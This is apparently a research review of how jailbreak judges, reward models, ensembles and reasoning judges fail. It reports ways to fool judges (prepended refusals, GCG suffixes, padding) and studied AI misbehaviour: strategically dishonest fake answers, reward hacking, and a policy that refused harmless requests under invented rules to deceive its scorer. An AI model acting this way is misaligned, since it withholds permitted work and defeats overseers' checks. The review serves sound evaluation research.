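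In Schwinn and colleagues' audit, people labelled only answers that one judge, StrongReject, had already flagged. This saves labour, since most refusals never reach a human reader, but it also removes the easiest cases. For example, a judge that recognises all of 800 plain refusals and guesses on 200 answers that look like compliance would be right 90% of the time overall, but only 50% of the time on the 200 answers that this kind of audit would examine.

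Balancing the two classes adds to the effect. At the threshold used to select the answers, StrongReject would score exactly 50% on the balanced set because it had called every answer harmful. Judges that resemble StrongReject also tend towards 50%. The area under the ROC curve doesn't depend on a threshold, but it also falls when the sample leaves out the answers that are easiest to tell apart.

So the coin-flip result applies to answers that one judge has already flagged. These answers are important because attack success rates count them, but the result doesn't show that the judges are useless on the whole output of an attack.

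In *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, Mu (2026) obtained much better results from six judges on two other sets of human labels. One set contained 330 answers from GPT-4o mini, with no refusals. The best judge, JADES, classified 95.2% of them correctly, and StrongReject 93.0%. A judge that never flagged anything would have reached 78%, so these figures are less impressive than they look, but they are still well above chance. Leaving out refusals therefore can't fully explain Schwinn and colleagues' result. Mu's data also involved different attacks and a different target model, and five of the six judges ran on a recent 27-billion-parameter model. It isn't clear which of these differences matters most.

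The selection leaves a second gap, because nobody labelled the answers that StrongReject had passed. Precision-corrected success rates leave out any harmful answers among them. Biroli's audit gives an idea of how many harmful answers judges can miss. People found 3 among 96 answers that both of its judges had passed. The two judges had passed about 3.8 million answers, so the same rate would mean roughly 119,000 harmful ones, four times as many as the judges had flagged between them. This estimate is very rough, and the audit counted even partial or degraded harmful content, but the lower end of the estimate's 95% interval is still about 40,000.

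Some of Schwinn and colleagues' figures also need correcting. They report 1,437 harmful and 5,205 harmless samples, which add up to 6,642. That makes the harmful share 21.6%, but the percentages printed with these counts don't match them. The mismatch matters because the harmful share of a sample that StrongReject selected is also StrongReject's precision on that sample. The judges' average accuracy before the researchers removed difficult behaviours appears as 57% in one place and 53% in another. The abstract of the version accepted at the machine learning conference ICML keeps the total of 6,642 and the phrase "near random chance" but gives neither breakdown. The four-point gap doesn't change the main finding, but it leaves it uncertain how much the proposed remedy helps.

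That remedy is ReliableBench, a set of the 41 behaviours that the judges scored most accurately, with an average accuracy of 70%. Picking the best 41 out of 100 is bound to raise the average on the same data, and some of the gain could disappear on new answers. It also favours harms that are easy to judge, which may not be the ones developers most need to measure.

### Two families of judge with opposite failures

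*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared the HarmBench classifier with three small general-purpose models prompted to act as judges, using 596 answers from HarmBench's validation set, each labelled by three people. The classifier caught 97% of the harmful answers, but 16.5% of the answers it flagged were harmless. The prompted judges raised few false alarms but caught only between 6% and 65% of the harmful answers.

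People labelled about 45% of the answers harmful. The next table uses Gao's precision and recall (the share of harmful answers a judge catches) to calculate the harmful rate each judge would have reported for the same set, before and after the precision correction.

| Judge | Share flagged | After the precision correction |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 52.9% | 44.1% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 36.2% | 29.4% |
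| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.4% | 7.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 3.0% | 2.7% |

The correction works well for the classifier but makes the other three worse, because it removes false positives without accounting for the harmful answers that a judge missed. Dividing by recall would fix this, but estimating recall requires human labels on answers the judge passed, which an audit of flagged answers doesn't collect.

Gao didn't tune the judges' prompts and left the strongest commercial models for later work, so the very low recall may not be typical of all prompted judges. Newer judges can still disagree a lot. *MultiBreak* (2026), a benchmark of multi-turn jailbreaks, reports a gap of about 30% between two recent judges' attack success rates on each of two models.

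Gao then attacked the judges by adding harmless text around answers that they had correctly flagged. For the prompted judges, at least one of four additions changed the verdict in 57% to 100% of cases. A one-sentence refusal placed before the harmful content was enough in 39% to 88%. (The two highest rates rest on only 47 and 16 answers.) The HarmBench classifier changed its verdict in just 3.4% of cases. It was much weaker against GCG, which uses a model's gradients to find a string of tokens that pushes its output in a chosen direction. Using the classifier's weights, which anyone can download, this attack reversed 21 of 30 confident verdicts with a 20-token suffix.

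An earlier study shows that ordinary accuracy poorly predicts resistance to attack. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) tested four specialised judges on 100 answers, half of them harmful. WildGuard was the most accurate, missing only 2% of the harmful answers, but it missed all of them when the researchers put harmless passages before and after each answer.

The HarmBench classifier can fail even without an attacker. When Eiras and colleagues had a language model rewrite the answers as stories, the share of harmful answers that the classifier missed rose from 12% to 36%. People who labelled the stories without seeing the original labels gave the same verdicts as before. In the same study, the classifier also handled very long added text worse than in Gao's test, missing 94% of the harmful answers at the greatest length. Gao had shown the judges only the first 512 tokens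 of each answer, so that test couldn't have revealed this weakness.

### Human labels as a stopping point

All of these comparisons treat the human label as correct. One reason to doubt the labels is that people disagree. In one of Mu's datasets, three annotators had an agreement score of 0.823, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), which scored 600 jailbreak attempts, reports 0.80 on a similar scale for two annotators. If the two classes were equally common, 0.80 would mean the annotators gave the same label 90% of the time.

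If their mistakes are independent and equally frequent, each annotator is then wrong about 5% of the time, and a majority of three is wrong less than 1% of the time. As with repeated votes by a judge, this gain disappears when the same feature of the text misleads everyone. Gao's work contains a small sign of this. Two people checked whether 80 of the answers that had fooled a judge still contained the harmful content. They disagreed about five, and in two of those the opening refusal had misled the annotator who called the answer harmless, just as it had misled the judges.

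Labeling time is another limit. If each answer takes two minutes, an optimistic assumption for long technical text, one person would need about 220 hours to label 6,642 answers. Biroli's four million would take about 67 years of full-time work. People can therefore label only a sample, and someone has to choose it. Sampling only flagged answers gives a good estimate of false positives but none of false negatives. Random sampling gives both estimates, but most of the labels go to unremarkable refusals.

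Researchers sometimes save effort by rechecking only disputed cases. *AI Security Leaderboard* relabelled every example on which its automatic evaluator and the first human label disagreed, without showing the annotators the earlier verdicts, and then settled the remaining disputes. This removes many careless errors, but it can't find answers that both the evaluator and the first annotator got wrong. Those errors matter most if an attacker has found a way to fool both.

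The label also depends on what people were asked to decide. Biroli counted an answer as harmful if it gave any of the requested content, however degraded. Mu counted partial successes together with full ones. *AI Security Leaderboard* was stricter, and for technical requests its annotators looked for an answer specific and consistent enough that an expert could "(hypothetically) meaningfully assess its accuracy". The annotators worked in red teaming and were not specialists in the subjects of the requests, and no expert had to assess the answers' accuracy.

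This last choice is sensible, because a careful reader can tell from the text alone whether it complies with a request. That is a principled reason to end the chain of checks with people when the question is compliance. But the text may not show whether a set of instructions would work in a laboratory. Compliance labels are often used as if they measured danger, and for that purpose stopping at human labels is a practical choice that works only as long as the responses that comply are also the ones that would help the requester.

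### Harmful-sounding answers that don't work

*Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (Panfilov, Kortukov et al., 2026) found that some leading models respond to dangerous requests with answers that sound harmful but contain subtle errors that make them useless. In one experiment, the instructions told the model that it couldn't be honest, helpful and harmless all at once, and had to choose which to give up. Some models chose to give up honesty, even though they could have refused the request. Because the experiment made the choice explicit, it doesn't show how often models do the same in ordinary use. The tendency varied unpredictably, even between models of the same family, and the researchers found no apparent cause.

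These answers fooled every tested judge that relied on the output alone. More capable models wrote more convincing fakes, so the problem may grow as models improve. A fooled judge counts the fake as a successful attack, which makes the model look more dangerous than it is. Fakes also undermine automated attacks guided by a judge's verdicts, because the search can settle on prompts that produce only fakes.

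Human labels offer little protection here. Someone without training in chemistry may accept a false recipe for the same reasons a judge does, and the audit would then record the judge's verdict as correct. The precision correction would fail too, because the fakes would count as true positives.

One way around this is to use questions with known answers. *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025) describes EvilMath, a set of ordinary math problems reworded to involve dangerous or unethical subjects. A model may treat such a problem as a harmful request, but anyone can check the solution. A comparison set rewords the same problems around magical creatures, to show whether a wrong answer comes from the harmful theme or just from the unusual wording.

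Panfilov and colleagues used problems of this kind to test a different sort of scorer, a linear probe. A linear probe is a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while producing an answer) instead of the answer itself. The probes reliably detected the fakes that the output-based judges had missed. The researchers also steered the model's behaviour using the direction a probe had learned, which is evidence that the probe had found something connected with the dishonesty rather than a coincidental pattern.

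A probe needs access to the model's internals, which outside testers of commercial models usually don't have. Its success on mathematics also has to carry over to subjects without an answer key. Faking a sum and faking a chemical synthesis might produce the same pattern of activations, but a chemist would have to check at least some of the syntheses to confirm it.

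## Reward model ensembles: several scorers with shared mistakes

If an attacker can fool one scorer, an obvious defence is to use several and hope that no output fools them all. Researchers have tested this most thoroughly on reward models, by optimising policies against an ensemble while a separate gold scorer measures whether the outputs really improve. Ensembles helped in these experiments, sometimes a lot, but optimisation still produced outputs that every member overrated.

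### How the true score rises and then falls

Overoptimisation means pushing a reward model's score past the point where a higher score still goes with better output. Measuring it with people would take a huge number of labels, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the people with a reward model of 6 billion parameters. This gold scorer labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the higher-scoring answer in each pair was marked as preferred. The researchers used these labels to train and validate smaller reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised against the smaller models and tracked the gold scorer's score as the true score.

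They optimised in two ways. In best-of-$n$ sampling, a language model writes $n$ answers and the reward model picks its favourite. This needs no training, but the chosen answers still differ from typical ones, with a Kullback-Leibler divergence of $\log n - (n-1)/n$. The other way was reinforcement learning. If $d$ is the square root of the divergence from the starting model, the true score followed these curves:

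$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The coefficients $\alpha$ and $\beta$ (unrelated to earlier uses of these letters) differ between the two methods. Roughly, $\alpha$ is how fast the true score improves at first, and $\beta$ is how strongly further optimisation counteracts that improvement.

Gao and colleagues connect $\alpha$ with ordinary noise. Suppose a reward model's score is the true quality plus independent random error, both normally distributed with the same variance. Then only half of any gain in the score is a real gain in quality. Such noise shrinks the gains but never turns them into losses. The losses, and so $\beta$, must therefore have a different main cause, probably answers unlike those in the training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may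 keep rewarding length after it stops helping. Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$.

The best-of-$n$ curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, where the true score is $\alpha^2/4\beta$. Gao and colleagues plotted their coefficients without listing the values, so the next table uses made-up ones, $\alpha = 0.8$ and $\beta = 0.2$.

| Answers sampled | $d$ | True score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
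| 10 | 1.18 | 0.67 |
| 147 | 2.00 | 0.80 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.76 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.53 |
| 24 million | 4.00 | 0 |

Most of the benefit comes within the first ten samples, and drawing 60,000 samples gives a worse result than stopping at ten. For reinforcement learning, the gains peak at a distance of $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ and are all gone at about 2.7 times that distance.

The researchers chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it then predicted the results up to $n = 60{,}000$.

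One of their examples shows that the gold scorer makes mistakes too. The question was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Out of 10 samples, a small reward model scored "A sponge" highest. Out of 100, its top answer was about a tornado, which the gold scorer rated much lower. Out of 30,000, its top answer was about a pothole, which the gold scorer rated 0.55, above the 0.48 it gave the sponge. The curves therefore measure how far one model drifts from another. Gao and colleagues say the main limitation of their work is that their setup leaves out the gap between labels and human intent.

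### What later work revised

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve used for reinforcement learning also fits methods that train no separate reward model. A quadratic curve in $d$ fitted about as well, so the result supports the curve's general shape but doesn't settle the exact formula.

Gao and colleagues found that more training data helped, but they had no clean law for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. In a simplified model, they prove that the best achievable gain grows roughly as

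$$\sqrt{\min(K, \log M)}$$

where $K$ is the allowed divergence from the starting model and $M$ is the number of comparisons behind the reward model. Once $K$ passes about $\log M$, the data can't support any further real improvement. Experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold scorer fitted this well, although for the smallest reward model a plain logarithm of $M$ did almost as well as its square root. Aouad and colleagues tested best-of-$n$ sampling and a reweighting of sampled answers, but not policy training.

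If the law is right, collecting more labels hardens a reward model very slowly. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons multiplies $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only 1.4.

### Three rules for combining scores

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, repeated the gold-scorer experiment with ensembles, usually of five reward models. They compared three ways of combining the scores $R_1, \dots, R_k$:

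- The mean, $\bar{R} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_i R_i$.
- The worst case, $\min_i R_i$.
- The mean minus a multiple of the spread, $\bar{R} - \lambda \cdot \frac{1}{k}\sum_i (R_i - \bar{R})^2$, where the spread is the variance of the scores.

Suppose four members give an answer 2 points and the fifth gives it 7, while all five give another answer 2.5. The first answer has the higher mean, 3 to 2.5, because of one member's high score. The second has the higher worst-case score, 2.5 to 2. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the second also scores higher under the spread penalty, 2.5 to 1.

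In best-of-$n$ sampling with up to 12,500 answers, all three rules finished with a true score up to about 30% higher than the average for single reward models. When Coste and colleagues flipped a quarter of the training labels to imitate disagreement among human annotators, the advantage grew to about 75%. The worst case and the spread penalty showed no overoptimisation, but the mean did overoptimise with the noisy labels.

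The ensembles were less effective under reinforcement learning. The two conservative rules reduced overoptimisation, but stopping it also required a small penalty, with a weight of 0.01, for moving away from the starting model. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which noticeably lowered the final score. Training against the ensemble's mean score increased the variance between members' scores by a factor of 2.5 to 3. This suggests that the policy was exploiting individual members, which is the kind of attack an ensemble can resist.

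The members had little chance to differ in other ways. They all started from the same pretrained model and trained on the same data. The order of the data varied, as did the random starting point for the layer that outputs the score. The gold scorer also provided their labels, so the experiment couldn't detect mistakes they learned from it.

### Changing the pretraining

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained five versions of T5, an older Google language model, from scratch at each of three sizes. They then fine-tuned each version five times on human preferences to make reward models. This let them compare ensembles whose members differed in pretraining with ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning.

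Bradley-Terry scores have no fixed zero, which makes them harder to combine. One ensemble member might give an answer the lowest score simply because its scale sits lowest. To address this, Eisenstein and colleagues added a term to the loss that pulls the scores towards zero. They also used the standard deviation instead of the variance in their spread penalty.

The reward models' accuracies on ordinary test data typically varied by less than a percentage point, but optimisation revealed differences between them. When two of the largest reward models each picked the best of 64 summaries, they chose the same one 43% of the time if they shared their pretraining and 26% of the time if they didn't.

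This extra diversity improved the ensembles. For the same summarisation task, a larger reward model compared the chosen summaries with those of the original policy. Summaries chosen by a single reward model won 85.3% of the time, compared with 87.3% for an ensemble with varied fine-tuning and 90.0% for one with varied pretraining. The ensemble with varied pretraining therefore lost about a third less often than the single model. The rule for combining scores mattered less, and the plain mean was usually the best or close to it.

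In reinforcement learning, the ensembles mostly delayed the decline. The table shows the larger reward model's score for a chatbot trained against the mean score of the smallest reward models. A lower penalty weight lets the chatbot move further from its starting point.

| Trained against | Penalty 0.1 | Penalty 0.05 | Penalty 0.025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | 1.43 | 1.03 | −0.35 |
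| Ensemble, varied fine-tuning | 1.50 | 1.50 | 0.04 |
| Ensemble, varied pretraining | 1.51 | 1.75 | 1.22 |

With bigger reward models, the ensembles' scores kept rising over this range. But the evaluator was trained on the same preference data as the reward models it was checking. When Eisenstein and colleagues instead evaluated the outputs with PaLM 2, a language model that wasn't trained on those data, they found more reward hacking. The first evaluator had probably overrated some of the same outputs as the ensemble.

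### Errors that every member shared

The researchers also read the trained policies' outputs and found habits that no ensemble had prevented. Lists made up about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected chatbot answers in the preference data, but about half of the policy's answers after training against the ensemble. Summaries doubled in length and copied much longer passages from the source. A policy trained for factual accuracy instead wrote short summaries that left out numbers, since a vague summary contains fewer claims that could be false.

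Most ensemble members rewarded the same habits, so neither averaging their scores nor penalising disagreement could help. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that members disagree about borderline cases, but that far from the training data they can all extrapolate in the same wrong direction. During training, the policy moves towards outputs where the members share this error.

### Why independent errors multiply away

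Suppose five safety scorers each miss 10% of harmful outputs, and an output passes only if all five miss it. If their errors are independent, a harmful output has a $0.1^5$ chance of passing, or 1 in 100,000.

Now suppose that 2% of harmful outputs have some feature that fools all five scorers. To keep each scorer's total at 10%, let each miss the remaining outputs independently with probability $q$, so that $0.02 + 0.98q = 0.1$ and $q \approx 0.082$. The chance that all five miss a harmful output is then

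$$0.02 + 0.98 \times 0.082^5 \approx 0.020$$

That is 2,000 times higher than before, even though each scorer is as accurate as it was. Adding scorers has shrunk the independent part to a few in a million but hasn't reduced the shared part, so a sixth scorer with the same blind spot would make almost no difference.

An attacker that tries 500 harmful outputs has about a 0.5% chance of getting at least one past five independent scorers, but a chance above 99.99% if the scorers have the shared blind spot.

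Averaging works in a similar way. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, use a standard formula for the variance $V$ of the average error of $J$ scorers, each with error variance $\sigma^2$ and an average correlation of $\rho$ between their errors:

$$V = \frac{\sigma^2}{N}, \qquad N = \frac{J}{1+(J-1)\rho}$$

Averaging five scorers with uncorrelated errors cuts the error variance to a fifth of a single scorer's. If their errors have a correlation of $\rho = 0.5$, five scorers cut it only to 60%, and a hundred cut it to just over 50%. At this correlation, an ensemble of any size reduces the variance less than two independent scorers would.

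*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves a matching result for policies. As an ensemble of unbiased reward models grows, the policy's true reward approaches the best possible value. If the members share a bias, the policy approaches the optimum for the biased average instead.

### Averaging weights instead of scores

Running an ensemble of five takes about five times as much compute as running one model. WARM (Ramé and colleagues, 2024) averages the reward models' parameters into a single model that needs no more compute to run than one member. *UMM-RM* (2025) credits this approach with better reliability on outputs outside the training data.

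But a merged model gives only one score, so there is no spread between members' scores to penalise. Parameters from separately pretrained models also don't generally line up, so a simple average of them is useless. Eisenstein and colleagues note that the work on weight averaging covers only members that differ in fine-tuning, so WARM lacks the diversity in pretraining that helped most in their own experiments.

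### Diverse panels in 2025 and 2026

Developers can now build panels from models made by different companies, which should differ more than five copies of T5. Rentschler and Roberts (2026) tested such a panel under optimisation in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*. They trained a small Qwen model on school mathematics, rewarding it when evaluators answered "Yes" when asked whether its solution was correct. When the model was its own evaluator, accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, but much later in training it collapsed while the reward kept rising. The model had learned to write empty assurances such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer".

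The researchers then averaged the verdicts of four evaluators: the policy itself and models from Meta, Hugging Face and Mistral. The reward became smoother, but accuracy collapsed again because the policy found patterns of empty reasoning that most of the evaluators approved. This is direct evidence against relying on a varied panel, though not against every version of the idea, because the evaluators were small, one of them was the policy being trained, and the researchers didn't test the worst-case rule.

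A smaller test by Afrin and Shihab was more encouraging. When picking the best of 32 answers to mathematics problems, five judges together chose a correct answer slightly more often than single judges did, and overstated the quality of the chosen answers much less. No other way of combining the scores was clearly better than the plain mean at finding correct answers. However, the model writing the answers got only 3% of them right, so there was little room for one rule to outperform the others.

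Other recent studies measure how independent judges are when nobody is attacking them. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, estimated that ten judges, made from five open models with two prompts each, carried as much information as 3.5 independent ones. Three stronger judges, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, were right 91% to 93% of the time on a general benchmark, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. By the formula above, they are worth 1.4 independent judges. Some of these shared errors may be mistakes in the benchmark's labels, which would account for a larger share of the measured errors when judges are this accurate.

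*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models tend to make more similar mistakes. Using a different kind of judge may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that the errors of language models and specialised decision models were also correlated.

### Whether agreement can end the regress

Diversity makes an attacker's job harder. A trick that works on one member earns less reward when the ensemble averages its scores, and may earn none when it takes the lowest. Adding weak judges to strong ones can also help. When Hossain and colleagues added five open models to six leading ones, the panel's effective size rose from 1.9 to 3.8. The majority vote's accuracy on 300 safety comparisons rose from 67% to 71%, although with so few pairs this could be due to chance. On the general benchmark, the three strongest judges did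 better alone than the mixed panel.

But agreement can't show that a panel is right, as Afrin and Shihab prove with a short argument. If five judges all give an answer 7 points, its true quality could be 7, or it could be 2 with every judge overrating it by 5. The scores are identical in both cases, so no calculation on them can tell the two apart. A spread penalty reacts only to disagreement, so it would be zero either way. The audit of safety judges found real cases where the judges were nearly unanimous and people contradicted them.

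Some shared errors can be detected without labels. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) counts cases in which models contradict themselves in the same way, since contradictory answers can't all be right. This count is only a minimum for shared error, because models can also be wrong without contradicting themselves. The training system Adv-RM uses disagreement among scorers to find attacks.

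Treating the panel's agreement as the final check is therefore a practical choice, and it is reasonable only if somebody has checked the panel against outside evidence on the outputs that optimisation produces. A small amount of evidence may be enough. Rentschler and Roberts showed a single evaluator the correct answer for 1% of the training problems, and this largely prevented the collapse that four evaluators had failed to stop. For harmfulness, the outside evidence would have to come from people, and nobody knows whether 1% would be enough when their labels can be wrong.

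## Reasoning judges: what happened when the judge was made stronger

Developers can try to build a better scorer instead of adding more of them. A common way to improve a judge is to have it reason, which means writing out its thinking before giving a verdict. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, tested whether this stops reward hacking. It did by their main measure, but when they read the outputs, they found that the policies had learned to deceive the scorer behind that measure.

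### How the experiment worked

Liu and colleagues followed the design of the gold-scorer experiments on reward models. Their gold scorer was gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model that reasons before it answers. It scored about 164,000 answers to user requests from 0 to 9. They used these scores to train judges, which were open Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters.

Some judges learned to output a score without reasoning first. The reasoning judges first learned to imitate the gold scorer's written reasoning as well as its scores. They were then trained with reinforcement learning, where the reward was $1 - (\hat{s}-s)^2/81$ for a judge's score $\hat{s}$ and the gold scorer's score $s$, or −1 for a malformed verdict. Reinforcement learning mainly fixed formatting, cutting malformed outputs from 5–10% to under 1%, so most of what the judges learned seems to have come from imitation.

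The researchers then trained three small policies (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 4B) against the judges for up to 1,200 steps. A full run with a reasoning judge took about 120 hours on 64 GPUs and produced more than a million scored answers. During training, the gold scorer graded the policies on 1,000 requests they hadn't trained on.

### What the scores showed and what the outputs showed

Most policies trained against judges that didn't reason reached the maximum score of 9 from their training judge, while their scores from the gold scorer eventually fell. Larger judges raised the peak gold score and delayed the fall, but even the 14-billion-parameter judge didn't prevent it. Penalising the policy for moving away from its starting point didn't prevent it either, at any of the four penalty strengths tested.

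Policies trained against the 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges did well with both scorers. Their gold scores rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps, then quickly. The 1.7-billion-parameter reasoning judge was too weak, and policies trained against it still got worse. From the scores alone, reasoning appeared to have solved the problem.

Liu and colleagues then inspected about 100 answers from the Llama policy trained against the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge and found the same strategy throughout. The policy refused harmless requests, cited an invented rule against them, and added text that praised the refusal. The gold scorer gave 9 out of 9 to a refusal to write a short essay about habits for success.

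Liu and colleagues had already instructed the judge to check whether an answer was "adversarially crafted to achieve a high score" and, if so, to treat it as very poor. The instructions also marked where the answer began and ended. They had added these safeguards after seeing manipulative outputs in early runs. They later rewrote the instructions to target the new strategy specifically, but the gold scorer still missed it.

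In the essay example, the gold scorer's written reasoning even concluded that there was no adversarial content. The scorer had treated the invented rule as real, and the refusal would have been correct if the rule had existed. More reasoning doesn't help much if the judge relies on a false premise from the answer it is judging.

### Similar accuracy, opposite results

The researchers varied the judge to find out what caused the difference. In the next table, an agreement of 100 is perfect and 0 is chance. The last column describes how the gold scorer rated the policies by the end of training.

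| Judge | Agreement with the gold scorer | Policies' final gold scores |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Low |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | Low |
| 4B, reasoning, never shown the gold scorer's reasoning | 85.1 | Low |
| 4B, reasoning, imitating the gold scorer | 85.9 | High |
| 8B, reasoning, imitating the gold scorer | 89.3 | High |

The rubrics were lists of criteria that the gold scorer wrote for each request. They gave the 14-billion-parameter judge the best agreement in the table, but policies still hacked it. The two 4-billion-parameter judges differed by less than a point but produced opposite results.

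The amount of reasoning mattered too. Three versions of the 8-billion-parameter judge wrote an average of 43, 200 and 982 tokens before each verdict. Policies trained against the 43-token judge showed the worst reward hacking. Those trained against the 200-token judge were stronger, but on average not as strong as those trained against the 982-token judge.

But these comparisons only show what a judge needs to train policies that score well with gpt-oss-120b, which isn't the same as writing good answers. One plausible explanation for the deceptive answers is that a judge that imitates the gold scorer's reasoning also copies its weaknesses, so tricks that work on the copy also work on the original. Another is that reasoning blocks the easy tricks, so the policy learns tricks that work on strong judges in general. Testing the deceptive answers on reasoning judges that weren't trained on the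 gold scorer's reasoning would help tell these explanations apart.

A later experiment on mathematics partly explains why agreement on ordinary answers predicts so little. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) observe that a policy can learn a trick only if it sometimes produces it and the judge sometimes accepts it. They call the product of these two rates the trick's exposure. Suppose a policy writes 256 answers per training step. A trick that appears in 4% of them and the judge accepts 60% of the time earns about six rewards per step. A trick that the judge accepts 90% of the time but appears in only 0.3% of answers earns less than one.

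Lyu and colleagues planted 14 known tricks in a small policy at different rates and then trained it against various judges. In 12 of the main runs the policy came to exploit a trick, and the first trick it exploited was always the one with the highest exposure. The judge's overall accuracy predicted exploitation worse than chance. On hard problems, policies exploited a fine-tuned judge in all three runs, although it was 97.9% accurate. They exploited the model it was built from, which was 93.3% accurate, in only one of three.

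Exposure is a useful warning sign for tricks that somebody has already listed. But it would probably have missed the invented rules in Liu and colleagues' experiment, which seem to have taken hold only after hundreds of steps.

### Transfer to judges that took no part in training

The deception also worked on a judge from outside the experiment. Liu and colleagues used the public benchmark Arena-Hard-V2, with GPT-4.1 comparing each model's answers with a baseline model's. On creative writing, where the baseline was Gemini 2.0 Flash, the Llama policy won about 90% of the time. That ranked the 8-billion-parameter model above Gemini 2.5 and just below OpenAI's o3. A 70-billion-parameter model from the same Llama generation scored 36%.

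On the benchmark's harder technical prompts, the same policy won only 39% of comparisons. Liu and colleagues then repeated the training with a reasoning judge that compared two answers instead of scoring one. This took about six times as long, and the new policy won 91% of comparisons on creative writing and 86% on the hard prompts, again through deceptive outputs. GPT-4.1 tended to treat requirements the policy had made up as the user's own. So comparing answers, which had shown advantages in other experiments, didn't protect against this kind of attack.

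GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b both come from OpenAI, so they may share weaknesses that other companies' models lack. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) provides evidence of transfer between models from different companies. A small Qwen model answered school mathematics problems, judged its own answers without seeing the solutions, and trained on the verdicts. The share of answers it approved rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that was correct stayed at about 20%. Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by suppressing the model's reasoning when it wrote answers.

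Other judges, which had supplied none of the training signal, then graded the wrong answers from before and after this training. Llama's acceptance rate rose from 48% to 57%, Gemma's from 76% to 92%, and a larger Qwen model's from 57% to 77%.

### Making the judge answer first

Zhou also found a remedy for this kind of problem. The judge still accepted 72% of the wrong answers when told to recompute the solution, but only 1.2% when made to write down its own answer before comparing, even though it could still see the other answer.

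If the judge reaches its answer independently and accepts only exact matches, it can approve a wrong answer only by making the same mistake. Its false positive rate therefore can't exceed its own error rate, which was about 7% on these problems. The policy can't influence that error rate, so this is a principled place to end the chain of checks, provided the judge can solve the problem and stays independent.

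The remedy works less well on harder or more open tasks. On programming problems, it reduced the gap between an 8-billion-parameter judge's approval rate and the true success rate from 38 to 23 points, but it made a 1.7-billion-parameter judge worse. For hard prompts, Arena-Hard-V2 already instructs the judge to write its own answer first, and the policy trained on comparisons still won 86% of the time. When many different answers are acceptable, the judge's own answer doesn't establish whether another one is good. The judge could still commit to a narrower judgment before reading the answer, such as whether the request is permissible, and that might have exposed the invented rules.

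### A scorer fooled from one level below

In Liu and colleagues' experiment, the gold scorer was the check one level above the training judge. The policy learned to fool the gold scorer without ever receiving its scores as a reward.

This weakens the case for ending the chain of checks at a stronger judge. People usually hope the stronger judge will notice when a policy exploits the weaker one, which depends on the two making different mistakes. Training the weaker judge to imitate the stronger one probably makes their mistakes more alike. Imitation is a sensible way to improve the weaker judge, but it may make the stronger one less useful as an independent check.

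The policy also didn't need to be more capable than the gold scorer to fool it. The gold scorer had 15 times as many parameters, but it judged each answer separately, while the policy could try more than a million answers and keep what worked. The chain of checks ended only when people read the outputs and could easily tell a refusal from an essay. They might have missed a subtler deception.

### What a stronger judge still buys

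Stronger judges are harder to exploit. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained a half-billion-parameter policy on school mathematics against judges that answered yes or no without reasoning. The table shows the share of wrong answers that three Qwen2.5 judges accepted.

| Judge size | Before training | Steps 101–150 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 45% | 99% |
| 3 billion | 27% | 86% |
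| 7 billion | 16% | 47% |

A larger judge isn't necessarily a stronger one, though. An 8-billion-parameter Llama judge ended up accepting 76% of wrong answers, and a 7-billion-parameter OLMo judge accepted 89%. No judge raised the policy's accuracy by more than about four points.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) found the same tendency with larger models from Google. A policy hacked a judge weaker than itself, and hacked it faster when the researchers weakened the judge further. A trained critic kept the judge accurate for longer.

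The most encouraging result for strong judges comes from *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026). The researchers used gpt-oss-120b, the same model that Liu and colleagues' policies deceived, as the training judge for medical and science questions. The judge decided which specific criteria on a list each answer met, and a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 checked its verdicts. At each checkpoint, the researchers counted the criteria that the judge had newly credited but all three panel members rejected.

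With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% during training on medical questions. With gpt-oss-120b, it stayed between 15% and 21%. Specific criteria may leave less room for tricks that change a judge's whole view of an answer. But the count is a lower bound, because it leaves out any output that fooled at least one member of the panel.

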